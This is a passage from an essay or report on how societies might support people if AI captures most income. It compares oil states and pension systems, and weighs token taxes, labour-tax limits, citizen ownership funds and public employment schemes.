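| Alaskans | Wages and a small oil dividend | State fund | Yes | Yes, as workers, but they pay no state income tax | Regular dividends, cut since 2016 |
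| Retired Britons | Pensions, largely from current taxes | No fund behind the state pension | Yes | No | Pensions rise with wages or faster |
| Saudi citizens | Salaries, many from the state | State | No | Partly | Moderate incomes, few rights |
| Foreign workers in Saudi Arabia | Wages | Employers | No | Yes | Median income under half that of citizens |
| Equatorial Guineans | Little of the oil money | President's circle, in practice | No | Hardly | Deep poverty, high child mortality |
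| Venezuelans under Maduro | Wages and state aid | State | In name only | Partly | Poverty and mass emigration |

A state's source of income predicts little about how well its people live, since oil supports both Norway and Equatorial Guinea. Legal ownership predicts little more, because the state controls the oil in both countries. Whether an economy needs people's work is also a poor guide. The Saudi economy could not run without foreign workers, yet their median income is 1,372 riyals a month, less than half that of citizens, while retired Britons do no paid work and live quite well.

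An effective vote is the explanation that best fits how these groups are treated. Every group that has one gets tolerable treatment, while those without one depend on the ruler's choices, which were good in Oman and terrible in Equatorial Guinea. But seven groups chosen by hand can't prove much. The countries with real elections are also rich and have courts that work, and either might be the cause. None of the groups has a vote in a state that needs nobody's work, which is the situation Drago and Laine fear. British pensioners vote alongside tens of millions of workers and taxpayers whom the state does need.

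### Replacing wages

If most income went to the owners of compute, as in Restrepo's model, governments would have to find new ways of getting money to everybody else. Taxing wages would not be enough. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of GDP:

*s*/(1 + *εs*).

Here *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how much taxable pay shrinks when tax rates rise. If *ε* is 1, an illustrative value, the limit is 37.5% of GDP when labour gets 60% of income, about 17% when it gets 20%, and about 1% when it gets 1%.

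Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax instead. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents on each dollar it billed for tokens. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count to stop companies from understating their sales. If it couldn't, the government would charge a standard amount for that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the company's systems. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has made the first two methods work reliably yet, and that a company running an open model on its own machines could escape the tax altogether.

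A larger gap in the design is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to business customers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims adjusters with agents would pay no tax on the agents' tokens, whereas the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour would charge it for each job it automated. Irwin and colleagues also prefer their tax to one on computing operations, because more efficient models would need fewer operations for the same work and so would be taxed less. But if competition halved the price of tokens, a tax set as a percentage of the bill would halve too, and only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

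Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year. A 10% token tax would cover that only if taxable spending on AI reached $31 trillion a year, roughly what the American economy produces now. The tax could still pay for a smaller program, such as support for people who have recently lost jobs.

Another approach is to make people owners. Norway's fund holds about $300,000 per person, and the country aims to spend about 3% of it each year, or $9,000 per person, mostly on public services. A fund that size for every American would need about $100 trillion, more than all the companies on American stock exchanges were worth in 2025. A country would have to build it up slowly, or do so after AI had made those companies far more valuable.

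In 1976 Sweden's trade unions proposed that large companies gradually transfer ownership to workers by giving new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that workers would control. If a company's yearly profit were 10% of its value, the funds would gain 2% a year and own half the company after about 35 years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds less than a decade later.

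Governments could also provide work. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Depression. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. Unlike cash payments, such jobs replace some of what people lose besides money. In the Gulf, though, many young citizens preferred to wait for a state job rather than take a private one, which has made it hard for governments to offer fewer state jobs.

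Governments can undo all of these arrangements. Alaska's legislature cut a dividend, Sweden's parliament abolished the wage-earner funds, and Gulf rulers withdrew subsidies. Giving people their own shares would take the money out of the yearly budget, but people could sell or lose the shares, and a later government could tax the holdings heavily. The British and Alaskan cases suggest that a payment lasts longer if most voters receive it and the law fixes the amount, as long as the government can still afford it.

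### Where the comparisons break down

Oil states need workers, many of whom come from abroad. Oman Observer's *Salaries drive Oman expat income, food drives spending* (2026) reports that foreigners make up 43% of the country's population and hold 1.4 million private-sector jobs. Gulf states have also relied on foreign engineers and companies to develop their oil. A ruler can send home foreign workers who complain, but he needs too many of them to send them all home. An AI-run state might not need even these workers.

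Oil states also have to find other income before the oil runs out, a pressure that Drago and Laine don't expect AI to create. Oman, for example, has passed a personal income tax on high earners that will start in 2028, according to the World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2025).

Pensions come out of what other people produce, so they take more from those people as the population ages. If AI did most of the work, supporting people would instead take a shrinking share of output. In the two-task economy with 10,000 units of compute, giving all 100 people the wage they earned before AI would take about 1% of output. But most pensioners worked for decades, and other voters accept that they have earned their money. A 25-year-old who had never found a first job would have to persuade voters on other grounds.
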